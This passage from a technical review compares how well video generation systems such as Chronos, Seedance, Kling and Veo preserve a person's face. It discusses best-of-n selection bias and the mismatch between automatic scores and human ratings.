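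Choosing the highest-scoring candidate also raises scores when the videos are no better. If five equally good candidates have scores that vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest will be about 0.06 above the mean on average. Chronos selects its videos using automatic scores similar to those used to compare it with other methods, so its totals probably include some of this effect. The other methods in the comparison did not select from multiple candidates.

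In the Chronos ablation, the Track 1 total was 0.683 with selection, compared with 0.665 for Seedance alone and 0.649 for Wan alone. In Track 2, selection raised the total from 0.642 for the better model to 0.653. These gains are modest, so most of Chronos's lead doesn't come from selection. None of these papers reports how often the face was plainly wrong, and an average total doesn't show this.

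The score must also recognise the better video. Gao and colleagues tested versions of their system, which improves Seedance 2.0's prompts and then repairs faulty segments, on 50 selected cases:

| Version | Face similarity | Overall automatic score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 0.476 | 0.680 | 3.42 |
| Prompts rewritten to Seedance's official guidance | 0.587 | 0.727 | 3.68 |
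| Full system | 0.544 | 0.713 | 4.01 |

People liked the full system's videos best, but videos made from the rewritten prompts scored higher on the automatic measure. A selector that relied on this score would often choose a video that people like less. The human rating covers both likeness and quality, so the disagreement may come from the scene more than the face. However, Gao and colleagues noticed that face scores could differ clearly between videos that seemed to preserve the person equally well. Their system also learned from its failures on the test cases, so it might do less well on new ones.

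### Commercial systems

Tests of commercial systems are harder to interpret because outside researchers can't inspect the models and don't always name the version. Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, can make a video from a photograph of a face. In the FaithfulFaces test of large movements, it scored 0.416 for face similarity, which placed it fourth among 11 systems, behind the open models Phantom and HunyuanCustom. It followed prompts better than all of them except FaithfulFaces. Wang and colleagues don't say which version of Kling they used, and they leave Kling out of their breakdown by head angle. HardID-Celeb doesn't include Kling either, even though ARGUS comes partly from Kuaishou.

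On the 2025 challenge data, Gao and colleagues measured a face similarity of 0.200 for Seedance 2.0, which accepts a reference picture with a prompt, compared with 0.239 for Phantom-14B and 0.193 for VACE-14B. Better prompts raised Seedance's score to 0.266. The researchers' system removes colour and skin texture from reference photographs by converting them into pencil-style drawings before sending them to Seedance. If they also did this in the comparison, the scores understate what Seedance can do with an ordinary photograph.

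The ablation in *Chronos* is fairer to Seedance, because it received the same kind of anchor frames as the open model Wan2.2:

| Video model | Likeness | Prompt following | Motion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance | 0.674 | 0.636 | 0.500 | 0.648 |
| Wan2.2 | 0.682 | 0.665 | 0.365 | 0.580 |

The likeness is practically the same, but Seedance's videos have more movement and look more natural. This is an advantage because a moving face is harder to preserve. The result also suggests that Seedance isn't simply better at retaining a face. These figures are averages over 100 cases, with no breakdown by head angle or over time.

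Wu and colleagues showed people pairs of videos from Google's Veo 3.1 and ConsID-Gen and asked which kept the object more consistent. The two did about equally well, although ConsID-Gen had two extra photographs to work from. Veo therefore seems to do well with a single view, at least for jewellery and similar products. In A2RD's tests, Veo still needed added memory to keep characters consistent when they returned after a long absence.

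None of these comparisons tests Kling, Seedance and Veo on the same photographs and prompts. The drift measurements discussed earlier used the same prompts for Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0, but those videos were generated from text, so they don't measure how well either system preserves a person from a user's photograph. A useful test would keep each system's version fixed, generate several videos from every photograph, and report all the results.
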